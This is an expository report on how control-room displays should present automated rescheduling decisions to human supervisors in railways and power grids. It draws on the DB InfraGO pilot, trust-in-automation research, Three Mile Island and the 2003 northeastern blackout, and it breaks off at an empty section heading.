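# What an operator's display should show about automated scheduling decisions

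## Automated scheduling and the supervisor's task

Automated scheduling uses software to set when activities happen, in what order, by which route and with which resources. Railways, power grids, airlines and satellite operators all follow such schedules, and events disrupt them all. A planner has weeks to check a timetable that software drew up for next year, but the person in the control room has only minutes to check a revision made while the trains are running, and is usually still responsible for the result. In this report, the *scheduler* is the software, and the *supervisor* is the person who monitors it and can change its decisions, whatever their job title (dispatcher, signaller, controller, grid operator). Choosing what the supervisor's screen should show about those decisions involves both software and human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems.

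Much of this has yet to happen in railways. Dispatchers in most of the world revise train schedules by hand. Knutsen, Mysterud and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Tree Search Strategy for Real-Time Conflict Resolution in Railways*, know of only a few exceptions: two large American freight railroads, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, and a less well documented installation on parts of the Swiss network. Deutsche Bahn's *AI in dispatching for a more modern railroad* (2024), a set of conference slides, names the lack of systematic assistance as the main challenge for the people who decide the order of trains. Pilot projects are under way, though, and one is documented well enough to follow from input to output.

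### The rescheduling cycle

A deviation is any difference between a stated plan and what is happening or about to happen, such as a late train or a power line carrying more current than expected. Rescheduling is changing the plan during operation in response to a deviation. To reschedule, a scheduler reads the current state, forecasts conflicts (two or more activities that need the same resource at the same time), searches for a new plan that satisfies the constraints and scores well on some objective, and then issues that plan or recommends it to someone. By then the state has changed, and the scheduler repeats these steps.

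*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes such a loop at the company that manages Germany's rail infrastructure. Each run begins with data from the operations centres: the track layout down to single signals, track closures, the timetable, the latest position messages from trains, and the routes already set by the interlocking (the safety equipment that keeps trains off each other's routes). The program takes a snapshot of this data and works out which routes and speed profiles are open to each train, and which routes cannot be used at the same time. Looking twenty minutes ahead is often enough, since so much can change after that, but single-track lines with widely spaced crossing stations may require looking further ahead.

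The search is hard because of the order of the trains. Knutsen and colleagues treat each conflict as a choice between having train A wait until train B has cleared the contested stretch and having B wait for A. Ten conflicts allow 1,024 combinations, and a choice in one place can create a new conflict further along. They use branch and bound, which settles the conflicts one at a time. After each choice, it computes the least delay that any completion of the partial plan could have, and it drops the partial plan if that minimum exceeds the delay of a complete plan it has already found.

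ADA-PMB uses the same kind of lower bound for quality control. It tries to minimise the total delay at passenger stops in its area, allowing for train priorities, and its commercial solver has 60 seconds per run. The program uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. For example, if the best plan found has an objective value of 100 and the solver has proved that no plan can have a value below 92, the gap is 8% and the program uses the result. If the solver had proved a lower bound of only 85, the gap would be 15% and the run would produce no recommendation.

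That 10% applies to the model, so a supervisor needs to know what the model leaves out. ADA-PMB omits conflicts over rolling stock and crews, partly because the data are unavailable, so a plan close to the optimum can still conflict with a driver's next duty. The program also optimises one area at a time. Zieger and Richta point out that even when neighbouring areas exchange their results, the outcome may not be the best for the whole network.

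In the last step, the program turns its solution into recommendations for the dispatcher. It first compares the solution with the present state, because trains have moved during the calculation. It then recommends changing the order of two trains or moving a train to another track or line. Each recommendation shows the trains involved, the place and the time left to act. In the pilot, recommendations appear in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, finds the trains in the main control system and, if the proposal seems reasonable, telephones the local signal setter, who carries it out. Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory and report that recommendations go unused because of it, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts, which the tool was built for. In the version they plan, a warning symbol appears at the conflict, where the dispatcher can accept or reject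 the proposal, and the signal setter can then do the same.

Power grid control follows the same cycle. The state consists of measured flows, the positions of circuit breakers and forecasts of generation and demand. The conflict is congestion, which occurs when a line exceeds its limit or would exceed it if any one other element failed. According to *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), engineers can reconnect parts of the grid, shift generation from one plant to another, limit consumption or draw on batteries. They mostly search for the right action by hand and test it in simulation. Their time is limited because an overloaded line heats up and expands until an automatic device disconnects it.

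In air traffic control, the scarce resource is how much work controllers can handle. A supervisor splits the airspace into more sectors when traffic builds up and merges them when it thins. Supervisors now do this alone, using information scattered over several platforms. The system that Mussi and colleagues sketch would monitor the traffic, predict when a new division will be necessary and put it into effect "either as recommendations or automatically", which would give the supervisor a rather different job in each case.

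### Recommending and acting

AI4REALNET, a European research project on railways, power grids and air traffic, has defined a use case for each of the two jobs. Its partners include the German and Swiss railways. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes both use cases. In *automated re-scheduling*, software manages the timetable in real time by changing the speed, order, routes or platforms of trains. A human operator constantly monitors the software, can adjust its configuration, and identifies when it needs adaptation or retraining. In *AI-assisted human re-scheduling*, an assistant analyses the trains and tracks in a dispatcher's area and recommends options when traffic departs from the plan, and the dispatcher chooses what to do.

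The simplest way to tell a scheduling assistant from an automated scheduler is by what happens when the supervisor does nothing. With an assistant, nothing changes until someone accepts a recommendation, so overlooking one loses only the improvement it offered. An automated scheduler's plan takes effect even if no one has examined it. To override the plan, the supervisor has to reject, change or suspend it before the trains' movements make it irreversible.

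Automating the scheduling also changes the work. A dispatcher with an assistant judges proposals one by one and can consider what the software lacks, such as operational priorities or local circumstances. The 2025 article by Mussi and colleagues adds that the roles can be reversed, with the dispatcher proposing a solution and the assistant checking it. The supervisor of an automated scheduler reviews its overall performance and adjusts its parameters: which trains have priority, how large a delay must be before the software reacts, and how it recalculates. Such an adjustment affects far more decisions than a single override. For example, raising the priority of freight trains to correct one bad decision will alter every later decision involving a freight train. The supervisor therefore needs to see patterns over hours or weeks as well as the current case.

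The two use cases are points on a scale. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's account of the project up to September 2025, lists full human control, a middle level at which people and software learn from each other, and full AI-based control. A tool may also move along the scale without anyone reconfiguring it. If dispatchers under pressure accept every recommendation unread, the assistant has in effect become an automated scheduler. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. GridOptions, by contrast, presents evidence for and against several options, so operators have no single recommendation to accept unread.

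### Awareness, trust and practice

All of these supervisors must maintain what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley described it as having three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. A dispatcher may see that a train is standing at a signal (level 1), understand that it is waiting for an oncoming train (level 2) and foresee that it will miss its slot at the next junction (level 3). Each level can fail by itself. A display of correct train positions supports level 1 but may do little for level 3. When an automated scheduler is at work, the supervisor must also perceive what the software is doing, understand why and anticipate what it will do next.

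Even so, a supervisor cannot redo in their head what a solver did in 60 seconds, and must eventually decide whether to rely on the result. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the automation impractical. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the automation is in the case at hand, so increasing trust helps only when the supervisor has too little.

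Trust can be miscalibrated in two directions. People who overtrust automation rely on it where its assumptions no longer hold, which Lee and See call misuse. A dispatcher does this by accepting a plan based on a position message that is ten minutes old. People who undertrust automation reject capabilities it really has, which Lee and See call disuse. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) gives the example of a distrustful driver who keeps hold of the wheel of an automated car although the automation would have driven more efficiently and more safely. The case at hand matters for a display because a scheduler that is right on most days can be badly wrong on the morning when a track closure is missing from its data, and its average record will not show which morning that is.

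Calibration requires information, which the literature divides into transparency and explanation, though not always in the same way. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, distinguishes them by time. Display transparency lets people understand what the system is doing in real time, while explainability lets them understand afterwards the reasoning behind an action or recommendation. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes them by function: transparency discloses information and explainability clarifies it. For a scheduler, the two accounts are reasonably compatible. Transparency is how far the supervisor can see the scheduler's current state, reasons, forecasts and limits. An explanation is an account of why it made one particular decision, or did not make another. For example, "train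 12 has priority over train 40" on a permanent display is transparency, while "train 40 is waiting because train 12 has priority" is an explanation of a single case.

How much a supervisor can use a real-time display or an explanation depends on the time available. In the committee's opinion, people in fast-moving work will decide mainly from the real-time display, and explanations will mostly improve their mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves) for the next occasion. The committee also records a more sceptical view, that these people are too overloaded to evaluate the software at all while working, so transparency has to come beforehand in training or afterwards in review. Railway dispatching falls somewhere between these positions, because a dispatcher who has 15 minutes before a conflict has time to read a sentence of explanation but hardly a page.

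All of this assumes that the supervisor is competent to use the information, but automation may erode that competence. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial process control, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, for which they may have provided little support. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires skill in control, and finding the fault requires skill in diagnosis. Automation removes the easy cases on which operators would have practiced both skills, which makes the hard cases harder. *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a commentary on her argument by Human Factors 101, adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time and that physical skills deteriorate without use.

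The argument about physical skill applies only weakly to dispatchers, who need little of it, but the argument about diagnosis applies much better. A dispatcher who used to settle forty conflicts in a shift knew the state of the line because each decision required it. A supervisor who intervenes twice a week is given a conflict the software could not resolve, has not followed the steps that led to it, and has to reconstruct the situation from the screen.

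### One late train

In a simple example, a single-track section takes 6 minutes to cross, and 2 minutes must pass after one train leaves before another may enter. Express E is due to enter from the west at 10:00 and local train L from the east at 10:08. E leaves at 10:06 and L may enter two minutes later, so the plan works with no time to spare.

The forecast now puts E 7 minutes late, at 10:07. L is still due at 10:08, so both trains would need the section at the same time, and the scheduler has to decide which goes first. If *e* and *l* are the times at which E and L enter, any safe plan must satisfy either *l* ≥ *e* + 8 minutes, with E first, or *e* ≥ *l* + 8 minutes, with L first. The scheduler keeps the planned order, so E goes first and L waits at the eastern end.

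This decision is easy to miss. It changes neither the order of the trains nor their track, and a display that lists only such changes, as ADA-PMB's recommendations do, would have nothing to list. Yet it is as much a decision as the reverse would have been, and the supervisor answers for it. Before accepting it, he or she needs to know:

- Which train has departed from which plan, by how much, and where is it now?
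- How old is the report behind the "7 minutes", how far could the forecast be off, and is the scheduler missing anything about this section?
- What will the wait do to L, and to the trains that depend on L or follow it?
- Why does E go first: because of a priority, a rule, a constraint, or a search that ran out of time?
- Could L go first instead, and what would that do to both trains?
- Until what time can the supervisor still change the order?

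## Showing what has deviated and where

A supervisor has to understand a disruption before acting on it. *Optimizing Rail Signaler Disruption Management in the German Railway System*, by Thomas-Friedrich, Michaelsen and Grippenkoven, reports that German signallers first gain a sufficient understanding of the situation and then deal with it. For express E and local train L, the supervisor first needs to know which train has deviated from which plan, by how much, and where it is now. Many displays show the deviation as a number of minutes beside the train, which is only part of this information.

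### What kind of deviation

An activity can run late or early, a route can close or slow down, and a resource such as a driver, a locomotive or a generator can become unavailable. A display should show the type of deviation because the remedies differ. A late train needs its track later than planned, while a train whose locomotive has failed may occupy its track until another locomotive fetches it.

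When a route is blocked, the supervisor also needs to know what still works. For *Disposition im Bahnverkehr*, Kohli (2015) observed and interviewed Swiss dispatchers to find out how well RCS-D, Swiss Federal Railways' dispatching software, serves them in a disruption. If a train stops near faulty points (the movable rails that lead trains from one track to another), RCS-D shows which section of track the train has entered, but not whether it is standing before, on or beyond the points. Other trains might still be able to pass, perhaps at reduced speed, but a dispatcher who cannot tell has to treat the points as unusable, which often disrupts far more traffic. In practice, dispatchers find out by looking at the signaller's screen or asking.

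Staff sometimes know the cause before any train is late. Kohli gives the example of a missing fence beside a cow pasture. Once someone reports it, RCS-D lowers the speed of trains on that stretch because of the risk of a collision. In a disruption, though, much of the information from the scene reaches the dispatcher by word of mouth, so the software may have no record of the cause. The display should then read "cause unknown", since an empty field could also mean that nothing is wrong.

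An operator can learn little from the size of a deviation without knowing when and where it began. If E lost its 7 minutes during one long station stop, it will probably still be about 7 minutes late when it reaches the single-track section. If it lost them gradually over the last four signals, it is probably still losing time.

Expected duration matters most for closures and failures. IN2DREAMS's *Visual Analytics of Railway Data and Models* (2018), a report from a European research project, describes how visualisation researchers at the University of Konstanz redesigned control-room displays with RFI, which manages Italy's rail infrastructure. They planned to show traffic operators how long a repair would probably take, with at least a measure of uncertainty or a time window. Staff who organise repairs would also be able to correct the inputs to that prediction, for instance when a crew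 starts late.

A display also has to separate what has happened from what the software forecasts. E was observed passing a signal 7 minutes late, while L has not yet lost any time and its delay is only forecast. Supervisors treat the two differently. RFI's operators told the Konstanz researchers that they usually leave a conflict alone until it is about 20 minutes away, because the prediction of a more distant one may turn out to be wrong. RCS-D makes a similar distinction for track restrictions, which it shows as hollow symbols 60 minutes before they take effect.

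### Late against which plan?

Before the scheduler reacts, E is 7 minutes late against the only plan. The scheduler then issues a new plan in which E enters the section at 10:07 and L at 10:15. A display that compares trains with the current plan now shows both on time.

Suppose E loses another 2 minutes. It will now enter at 10:09, and L, which has to stay 8 minutes behind it, will enter at 10:17.

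| Entry to the section | Timetable | Current plan | Latest forecast | Against timetable | Against current plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express E | 10:00 | 10:07 | 10:09 | +9 min | +2 min |
| Local L | 10:08 | 10:15 | 10:17 | +9 min | +2 min |

The two deviations differ by the amount the scheduler has already planned for:

forecast − timetable = (forecast − current plan) + (current plan − timetable)

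Both trains are 9 minutes late against the timetable: 2 minutes against the current plan, plus 7 minutes already built into that plan. A supervisor who sees only the 9 cannot tell whether the scheduler has dealt with the delay, and one who sees only the 2 may think that almost everything is fine, although passengers are 9 minutes late and may miss connections. A train can also be late by one measure and early by the other. If E recovered and entered at 10:05, it would be 5 minutes late against the timetable but 2 minutes early against the current plan, and L could enter at 10:13 instead of waiting until 10:15.

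RCS-D uses both baselines. According to Kohli, a train's planned run already includes current orders, while the figure beside the train shows how many whole minutes late it is against the target timetable. A dispatcher who doesn't know this would read "+7" as seven minutes behind the planned run shown on the same screen.

If the scheduler issues a new plan every time the forecast changes, the deviation from the current plan keeps returning to zero. E could slip from 10:07 to 10:08 and then to 10:09 without that column ever showing more than a brief +1. The display could instead compare the forecast with the last plan the supervisor accepted, and show when the scheduler issued that plan. An automated scheduler does not wait for acceptance, so its display could use the plan from 15 minutes ago.

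### Two characters in Zurich

A display can show a train's deviation from schedule in two characters. *Measuring deviations from schedule* (Raymond, 2001) describes an older display at the Swiss dispatching centre in Zurich that put them beside each train number. "09" meant 9 minutes late, and "++" meant more than 99 minutes late. "-8" meant 8 minutes early, and "--" meant at least 10 minutes early.

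The figure was more precise than it looks because the system had a scheduled time for every signal, not only for the stations and junctions on the drivers' schedule. The system updated the figure whenever a train passed a signal and entered the next block, the stretch of track up to the following signal. The same two characters appeared on the track diagram and the time-distance graph, so a dispatcher could move between the displays without converting anything.

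This display would show "07" beside E, but not whether the 7-minute delay was steady or growing, or whether a new plan already allowed for it. It would show no lateness for L until L passed a signal late, by which time L would already have been waiting. The display was even less informative about early trains, because two minus signs could mean 10 minutes early or 50. One of Kohli's pictures of RCS-D includes a freight train running 32 minutes early, which is enough to put it in another train's way.

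A figure updated only at signals also stays the same when a train stops between them. RCS-D therefore puts a question mark beside a train that has not passed a signal when expected. Kohli found that the question mark often appears when there is no disruption, so a dispatcher still has to find out whether the train, the forecast or the data is at fault.

### Three senses of "where"

A deviation has a physical location, a time and a place in the plan. It can also involve more than one physical location. Train E, which is late, is still well to the west, but the conflict would occur in the single-track section. A display that highlights only the late train directs the supervisor's attention to a stretch of line where there is nothing to decide.

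The conflict lasts from 10:08, when L was due to enter, to 10:13, when E leaves. Showing these times helps the supervisor put several conflicts in order and indicates which ones anyone is likely to examine. *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks* (Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues) reports that operators typically consider about 30 minutes after a conflict when they judge the results of a decision, because every additional train makes the picture more complex.

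The place in the plan is the set of activities and resources that the deviation affects. For E, these are two crossings, one stretch of track and whatever L is supposed to do next. This place can be far from the other two. Kohli describes a freight train that dispatchers must not send ahead of schedule, because it has to change drivers later and would then block a track that other trains need. Sending it early looks harmless locally but causes trouble later in a neighbouring area. Dispatchers share such knowledge informally, at meetings or in local notes, so a colleague from elsewhere may not have it.

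### What each view leaves out

A *track diagram* is a schematic map of tracks, points, signals, platforms and trains. It is the best view for seeing which track a train is on, which route signallers have set for it and whether the next section is free. It shows distances and directions less reliably. IN2DREAMS found that RFI's diagrams compress long lines to fit a row of monitors and sometimes draw a north-south track horizontally, and that trainees often struggle to find their way around the diagrams.

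A track diagram usually has no time dimension. At 09:51, the diagram correctly shows the section that E and L will both need as empty. The Konstanz researchers noticed the same thing in Italy, where operators typically settle conflicts in advance, so the conflicts never appear on the track diagram.

A *time-distance graph* shows the stations of a railway on one axis and time on the other. Each train is drawn as a line whose slope gives its speed, and the line is parallel to the time axis when the train is standing. RFI puts time on the horizontal axis, and the Swiss put it on the vertical one, with a "now" line across the graph. If E entered at 10:07 and L at 10:08, and both ran at constant speed, their lines would cross at 10:10:30, slightly east of the middle of the section. On single track, that crossing is the conflict. In the new plan the lines no longer cross, and L's line runs parallel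 to the time axis for 7 minutes at the eastern end. The graph therefore shows the scheduler's decision, which a list of changed orders and tracks would miss.

The graph follows one line of route at a time, so a train approaching from a branch appears only if the branch is also on the screen. It also reduces a whole station to one position on the axis, but RFI's operators asked to see which platform each train would occupy. Showing every platform cluttered the graph, so the Konstanz team displayed them only when an operator selects a station. The trains' lines then move to their platforms, and unused platforms turn darker. RCS-D has separate windows for a chart of track occupation in stations and a table of connections between trains, but it does not show shunting movements.

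Dividing information among views can leave a restriction out of the view an operator is using. In RCS-D, speed restrictions and switched-off overhead wires appeared only in a strip attached to the time-distance graph, while locked points appeared only on the track diagram. If signallers had closed a track by locking the points at both ends, RCS-D showed no closure. Kohli recommends repeating restrictions consistently in every view.

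Grid control rooms use a *single-line diagram*, which draws the three conductors of a circuit as one line and shows how power lines, transformers and circuit breakers connect. When the diagram includes live measurements, an operator can see which line carries too much current and which breakers could redirect it. Like a track diagram, it shows only the present state, not how long a line has been overloaded or how soon an automatic device will disconnect it. Software has to calculate and add any overload that would arise only if another line failed. The layout follows the electrical connections, so two lines in the path of the same storm may be far apart on the screen.

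No single view covers all three senses of "where", so the views need to be linked. RFI's operators work mainly with the time-distance graph and check the track diagram when a conflict appears. The two were not connected, and less experienced operators had trouble locating conflicts on the diagram. RFI asked for a link more than once. RCS-D already highlights a selected train in every view. A display could do the same for conflicts, so that selecting the crossing of E and L on the graph highlights the single-track section on the diagram. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Rajendran, Arleo and colleagues, 2025) coordinates a map, a time-distance graph, a calendar and a line chart in this way, though for planners who study past disruptions, and assesses the result through an expert interview.

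It is uncertain whether graphs are better than lists. *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations* (Charles, 2014) found that signallers in British signalling centres made plans and managed disruption more easily with a graphical tool for station platforms than with a list. In a later laboratory experiment with people who had no signalling experience, those using an automated electronic tool managed the station more efficiently than those using a list, but the list users understood the task better overall. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the graphical display from that of the automation, but it suggests that a supervisor can perform well with a display and still understand the task less well.

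### One fault, many alarms

E and L will both be 7 minutes late, so a list sorted by lateness would rank them equally, but only E has a problem of its own. In *Zoomable Level-of-Detail ChartTables for Interpreting Probabilistic Model Outputs for Reactionary Train Delays*, Slingsby and Hyde (2024) separate the delays a train causes from those it suffers. A live display can do this by listing L under E, with the note "waiting for E". Then, if E slips by 2 more minutes, the supervisor sees one existing delay increase instead of two new alarms.

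A single equipment failure can quickly set off several alarms. If a network device at a station fails and cuts off a ticket machine, two departure boards and a camera, the control centre receives five alarms for one fault. To group them by cause, software needs a record of which equipment depends on which. When alarms arrive close together, it traces the dependencies back from each failed item until it reaches one whose failure no other failure explains, and lists the others beneath it. This inference may be wrong. One of the departure boards may have broken down independently at the same time, and it would stay dark if a crew repaired only the network device. The display should therefore mark the cause as presumed until someone confirms it, and let the operator easily view the grouped alarms.

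The display should rank groups of alarms by how much each fault will disrupt traffic, which requires a forecast. The number of alarms in a group is a poor guide, since the five above may delay no train while a single alarm from a set of points can stop a line. A failure on E's route 15 minutes before E arrives should rank above the same failure on a siding that nobody needs until night.

When the Konstanz researchers visited, RFI's control centre neither grouped nor ranked its alarms. The centre received about 15,000 a day, or roughly ten a minute, according to IN2DREAMS, and a failing ticket machine triggered the same alert as a failing set of points. The asset managers, who oversee the equipment and send out repair teams, were supposed to acknowledge each alarm, but they stopped because the system froze for a second or two at every click. Unacknowledged alarms blinked, so the overview filled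 with blinking blocks. To work around this, the centre added three monitors with filtered lists of alarms from critical systems.

The researchers replaced each station's block with four tiles, one for each equipment category that RFI considered most important. In *Visualization For Train Management*, Cakmak, Castiglia and colleagues describe a version in which colour shows how severe the alerts are and a number shows how many there are. A manager can open a tile and go down through the hierarchy to the failed item. A calendar shows when that item failed before, and a ring-shaped chart of the whole hierarchy helps the manager trace faults that depend on each other.

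This design groups alarms by kind of equipment and largely leaves the manager to find a common cause. It also ranks alarms only roughly, because more of a station turns red when faults occur in several categories. Three minor faults could therefore look worse than one failed set of points, unless the severity levels reflect how each fault affects the trains.

The evaluation consisted of conversations with users. The team visited control centres in Milan, Florence and Genoa, interviewed staff and showed them successive versions in video calls and meetings. RFI's staff agreed that the revised time-distance graph was easier to follow and welcomed the changes to the track diagram. The judgement that the new alert overview seems less cluttered is the researchers' own. Cakmak and colleagues report no controlled test of whether managers found causes faster or overlooked fewer serious faults, and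 they say the work is unfinished and still needs evaluation.

Studies of decision support systems in control rooms often don't involve users in assessing the design. Of the 25 recent studies that Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined closely in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, only 11 did. Two of the 25 concerned railways.

Researchers have studied alarm problems like RFI's. In *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) examined how operators in a rail network's electrical control room handle alarms. They started from the premise that false alarms and floods of alarms can make it very difficult to diagnose faults and act on them. In *Situation Awareness-Oriented Alarm Visualizations*, Romero-Gómez, Díez and colleagues argue that alarm displays should support diagnosis as well as identification.

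### Two messages about train E

Suppose that E lost its 7 minutes at a station stop at 09:40, passed its last signal at 09:50, and that the scheduler issued the new plan at 09:51. A poor message would be:

> Train E +7. Conflict resolved.

The supervisor cannot tell from this which plan the 7 minutes refer to, whether they are still growing, where the conflict was or that L will pay for its resolution. A better message would be:

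> Express E has been late since 09:40, and the cause is unknown. At the last signal, at 09:50, it was observed running 7 minutes late, and the delay was steady. It is forecast to enter the single-track section from the west at 10:07, which is 7 minutes behind the timetable but on time under the current plan (09:51). Local L is on time now but will wait for E at the eastern end from 10:08 to 10:15.

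If the forecast for E then slips to 10:09, the poor message changes only from "+7" to "+9". The better message shows the deviation from the current plan changing from 0 to +2, and the supervisor can see that L will not be able to enter at 10:15.

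## Showing whether the data and the automation can be relied on

Almost everything the supervisor knows about express E comes from one observation, that it passed a signal 7 minutes late at 09:50. The forecast, the new plan and local train L's wait are all calculated from it. A supervisor who accepts the plan relies on that observation being correct and recent, and on the software still working. The data or the software can fail without changing anything on the screen. This happened, with serious results, at an American nuclear plant in 1979 and in an American grid control room in 2003.

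### Measured, estimated, commanded and assumed values

A value on a control-room screen can have four different origins.

| Kind of value | Origin | Railway example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | A sensor observed it | E passed a signal at 09:50 | The sensor is faulty, or the value is old |
| Estimated | Software calculated it from measurements and a model | E's position between two signals | The model does not match the railway |
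| Commanded | A person or program sent an instruction | L is to wait at the eastern end | The equipment or the driver does not carry it out |
| Assumed | Someone entered it, or the software uses a default | Crossing the section takes 6 minutes | Conditions have changed and nobody has updated it |

A single figure often combines measured and assumed values. The forecast that train E will enter the single-track section at 10:07 is an estimate that adds an assumed running time of 17 minutes to the measured time of 09:50. If one of E's motors has failed and the train needs 20 minutes, the measurement is still right but the forecast is 3 minutes too early.

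Mistaking a commanded value for a measured one contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce rising pressure in the reactor's cooling system and should have closed again within seconds. The control system sent the signal to close it, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the signal had been sent, and the operators believed that the valve had closed. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve on the same pipe, and by then the reactor core was overheating.

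Engineers had installed that light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, yet it misled the operators when the valve stuck open again. The light was not the only cause of the confusion. The operators attributed the high temperature in the valve's outlet pipe to a small leak they already knew about, and nobody had specifically trained them in the dangers of water reaching boiling conditions in the core.

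A sensor on the valve would have given the operators a measured value. Without one, the label should include only what is certain ("close signal sent"). The display should also show next to it any measurement that would differ if the command had failed, in this case the temperature of the outlet pipe.

Rescheduling has a similar gap between an instruction and its effect. In Deutsche Bahn's pilot, an accepted recommendation takes effect only once the signal setter has acted on it. If the display moves a train in the plan as soon as the dispatcher accepts the recommendation, it shows a commanded value as though it were a fact. For L, the display could show "accepted 09:51", then "signal setter confirmed 09:53", and then "standing at the eastern end 10:08" once a sensor has detected the train there.

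### How old is the value?

Even a correct measurement becomes less useful as it ages. Its age is counted from when it was taken, which may be well before the value reached the screen. A position report that spent four minutes in a queue is already four minutes old when the supervisor first sees it.

Age alone does not tell the supervisor whether something is wrong. At 09:58, E's last report is 8 minutes old. That is normal if E is not due at its next signal until 10:00. But suppose E was due there at 09:53, so that the report is 5 minutes overdue. There are two likely explanations:

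- The sensor or the message failed. E is running as forecast and will enter the section at 10:07.
- E has not reached the signal. It needs 14 minutes from there to the section, so it cannot enter before 10:12, and L cannot enter before 10:20.

In the second case L will be at least 12 minutes late instead of 7, and each further minute without a report adds another minute to the delay. A display that still shows "10:07" is right only if the sensor has failed. It would be better to show "10:07 if the sensor has failed, otherwise 10:12 or later", along with the time at which the report became overdue. RCS-D puts a question mark beside a train that has missed an expected signal, which warns the operator but doesn't show how late the train might be.

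This check works only if the software knows when to expect a report. Some equipment transmits a value only when it changes, so a value that has stayed the same for an hour could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the equipment sends at fixed intervals even when no value has changed.

### The blackout of August 2003

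On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and into Canada. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, had no working alarms for most of the two hours before the blackout, and its operators did not know this for most of that time.

The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. Shortly afterwards, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. No further alarms appeared on the screens or in the log. At 14:41 the main server running the program failed. A backup server took over automatically, but it inherited the stalled program and failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took as long as 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts kept drawing the last valid measurement as a straight line, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

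FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures because an automatic page had alerted them to each one. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running. These included the alarm program, but it was still frozen. The staff did not check with the control room whether alarms were coming in.

FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in a satisfactory state. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility called to say that a high-voltage line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, the first while carrying only 44% of its rated load. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer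 staff that the alarms were not working. By about 15:46, cutting off many customers around Cleveland and Akron was probably the only way to prevent the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06.

The rest of FirstEnergy's control system had mostly kept collecting correct data. Operators could have found the open circuit breakers by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to do so because they did not know that the alarms had stopped.

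A second organisation should have been able to warn them. MISO, the coordinator for the region, used a state estimator, a program that calculates the voltages and flows that best fit both measurements from across the grid and a model of which lines are in service. A separate program then uses the results to test what would happen if another line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped fitting the measurements acceptably because the model still assumed that one line was in service when it was not. An analyst corrected this and had good results by 13:07, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

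His colleagues discovered the mistake at about 14:40. By then another line had disconnected in a neighbouring region, and the model again listed it as in service. At 15:09 a MISO operator, asked about that line, wrongly said it was working. The staff corrected the model only after a telephone call to the neighbouring region's coordinator about twenty minutes later. The estimator and the program that depended on it were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

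The two failures called for different warnings. MISO's estimator detected that its model and its measurements disagreed, so the analyst knew something was wrong. After 13:07 the analyst had no such sign, because the last result was good but growing older. A display that showed the time of the last successful run, and warned when it was more than, say, ten minutes old, would have covered that case. FirstEnergy's alarm program produced neither an error nor a timestamped result.

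### Checking the software that checks the grid

An empty alarm list can mean that all is well or that the alarm software has stopped. The operator can reliably tell which only from something outside that software. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires grid operators, in *TOP-010-1*, to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples and adds that a stalled alarm processor must not cause its monitor to fail too.

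A watchdog waits for a signal, called a heartbeat, that should arrive regularly. The alarm processor might send one every 10 seconds, and a program on another computer would warn the operators after 30 seconds without one. FirstEnergy's restart shows how the simplest version can miss a failure. If the heartbeat comes from a part of the program that is still running, it continues while the part that processes alarms is frozen. A more thorough test feeds an artificial alarm into the system every minute and checks that it comes out. This test would have revealed the stall at around 14:15.

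The screen should show the time of the newest data. A clock that uses the workstation's time will keep running when the data stop, so it can't show whether the data are current. A chart should end at the last measurement instead of continuing as a flat line.

With a scheduler, a third possible reason for an empty list of recommendations is that the solver found no usable result. ADA-PMB, for example, makes no recommendation if its solver runs out of time before meeting the 10% limit. The supervisor should be able to tell "no change needed, checked at 09:51" from "no usable result since 09:46". The second message means that neither a person nor the software has checked the last five minutes for conflicts.

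A better health display would not have fixed everything in Ohio, but it could have helped the operator who dismissed the neighbouring utility's call. He was weighing the call against an empty alarm list, and a notice reading "no alarms processed since 14:14" would have given him a good reason to believe the caller. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects the idea that the alarm processor's failure was a cause, and attributes the blackout to decisions and omissions by the people and organisations involved. This view has some merit, since the computer staff received their warnings and did not pass them on.

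### What the scheduler is doing

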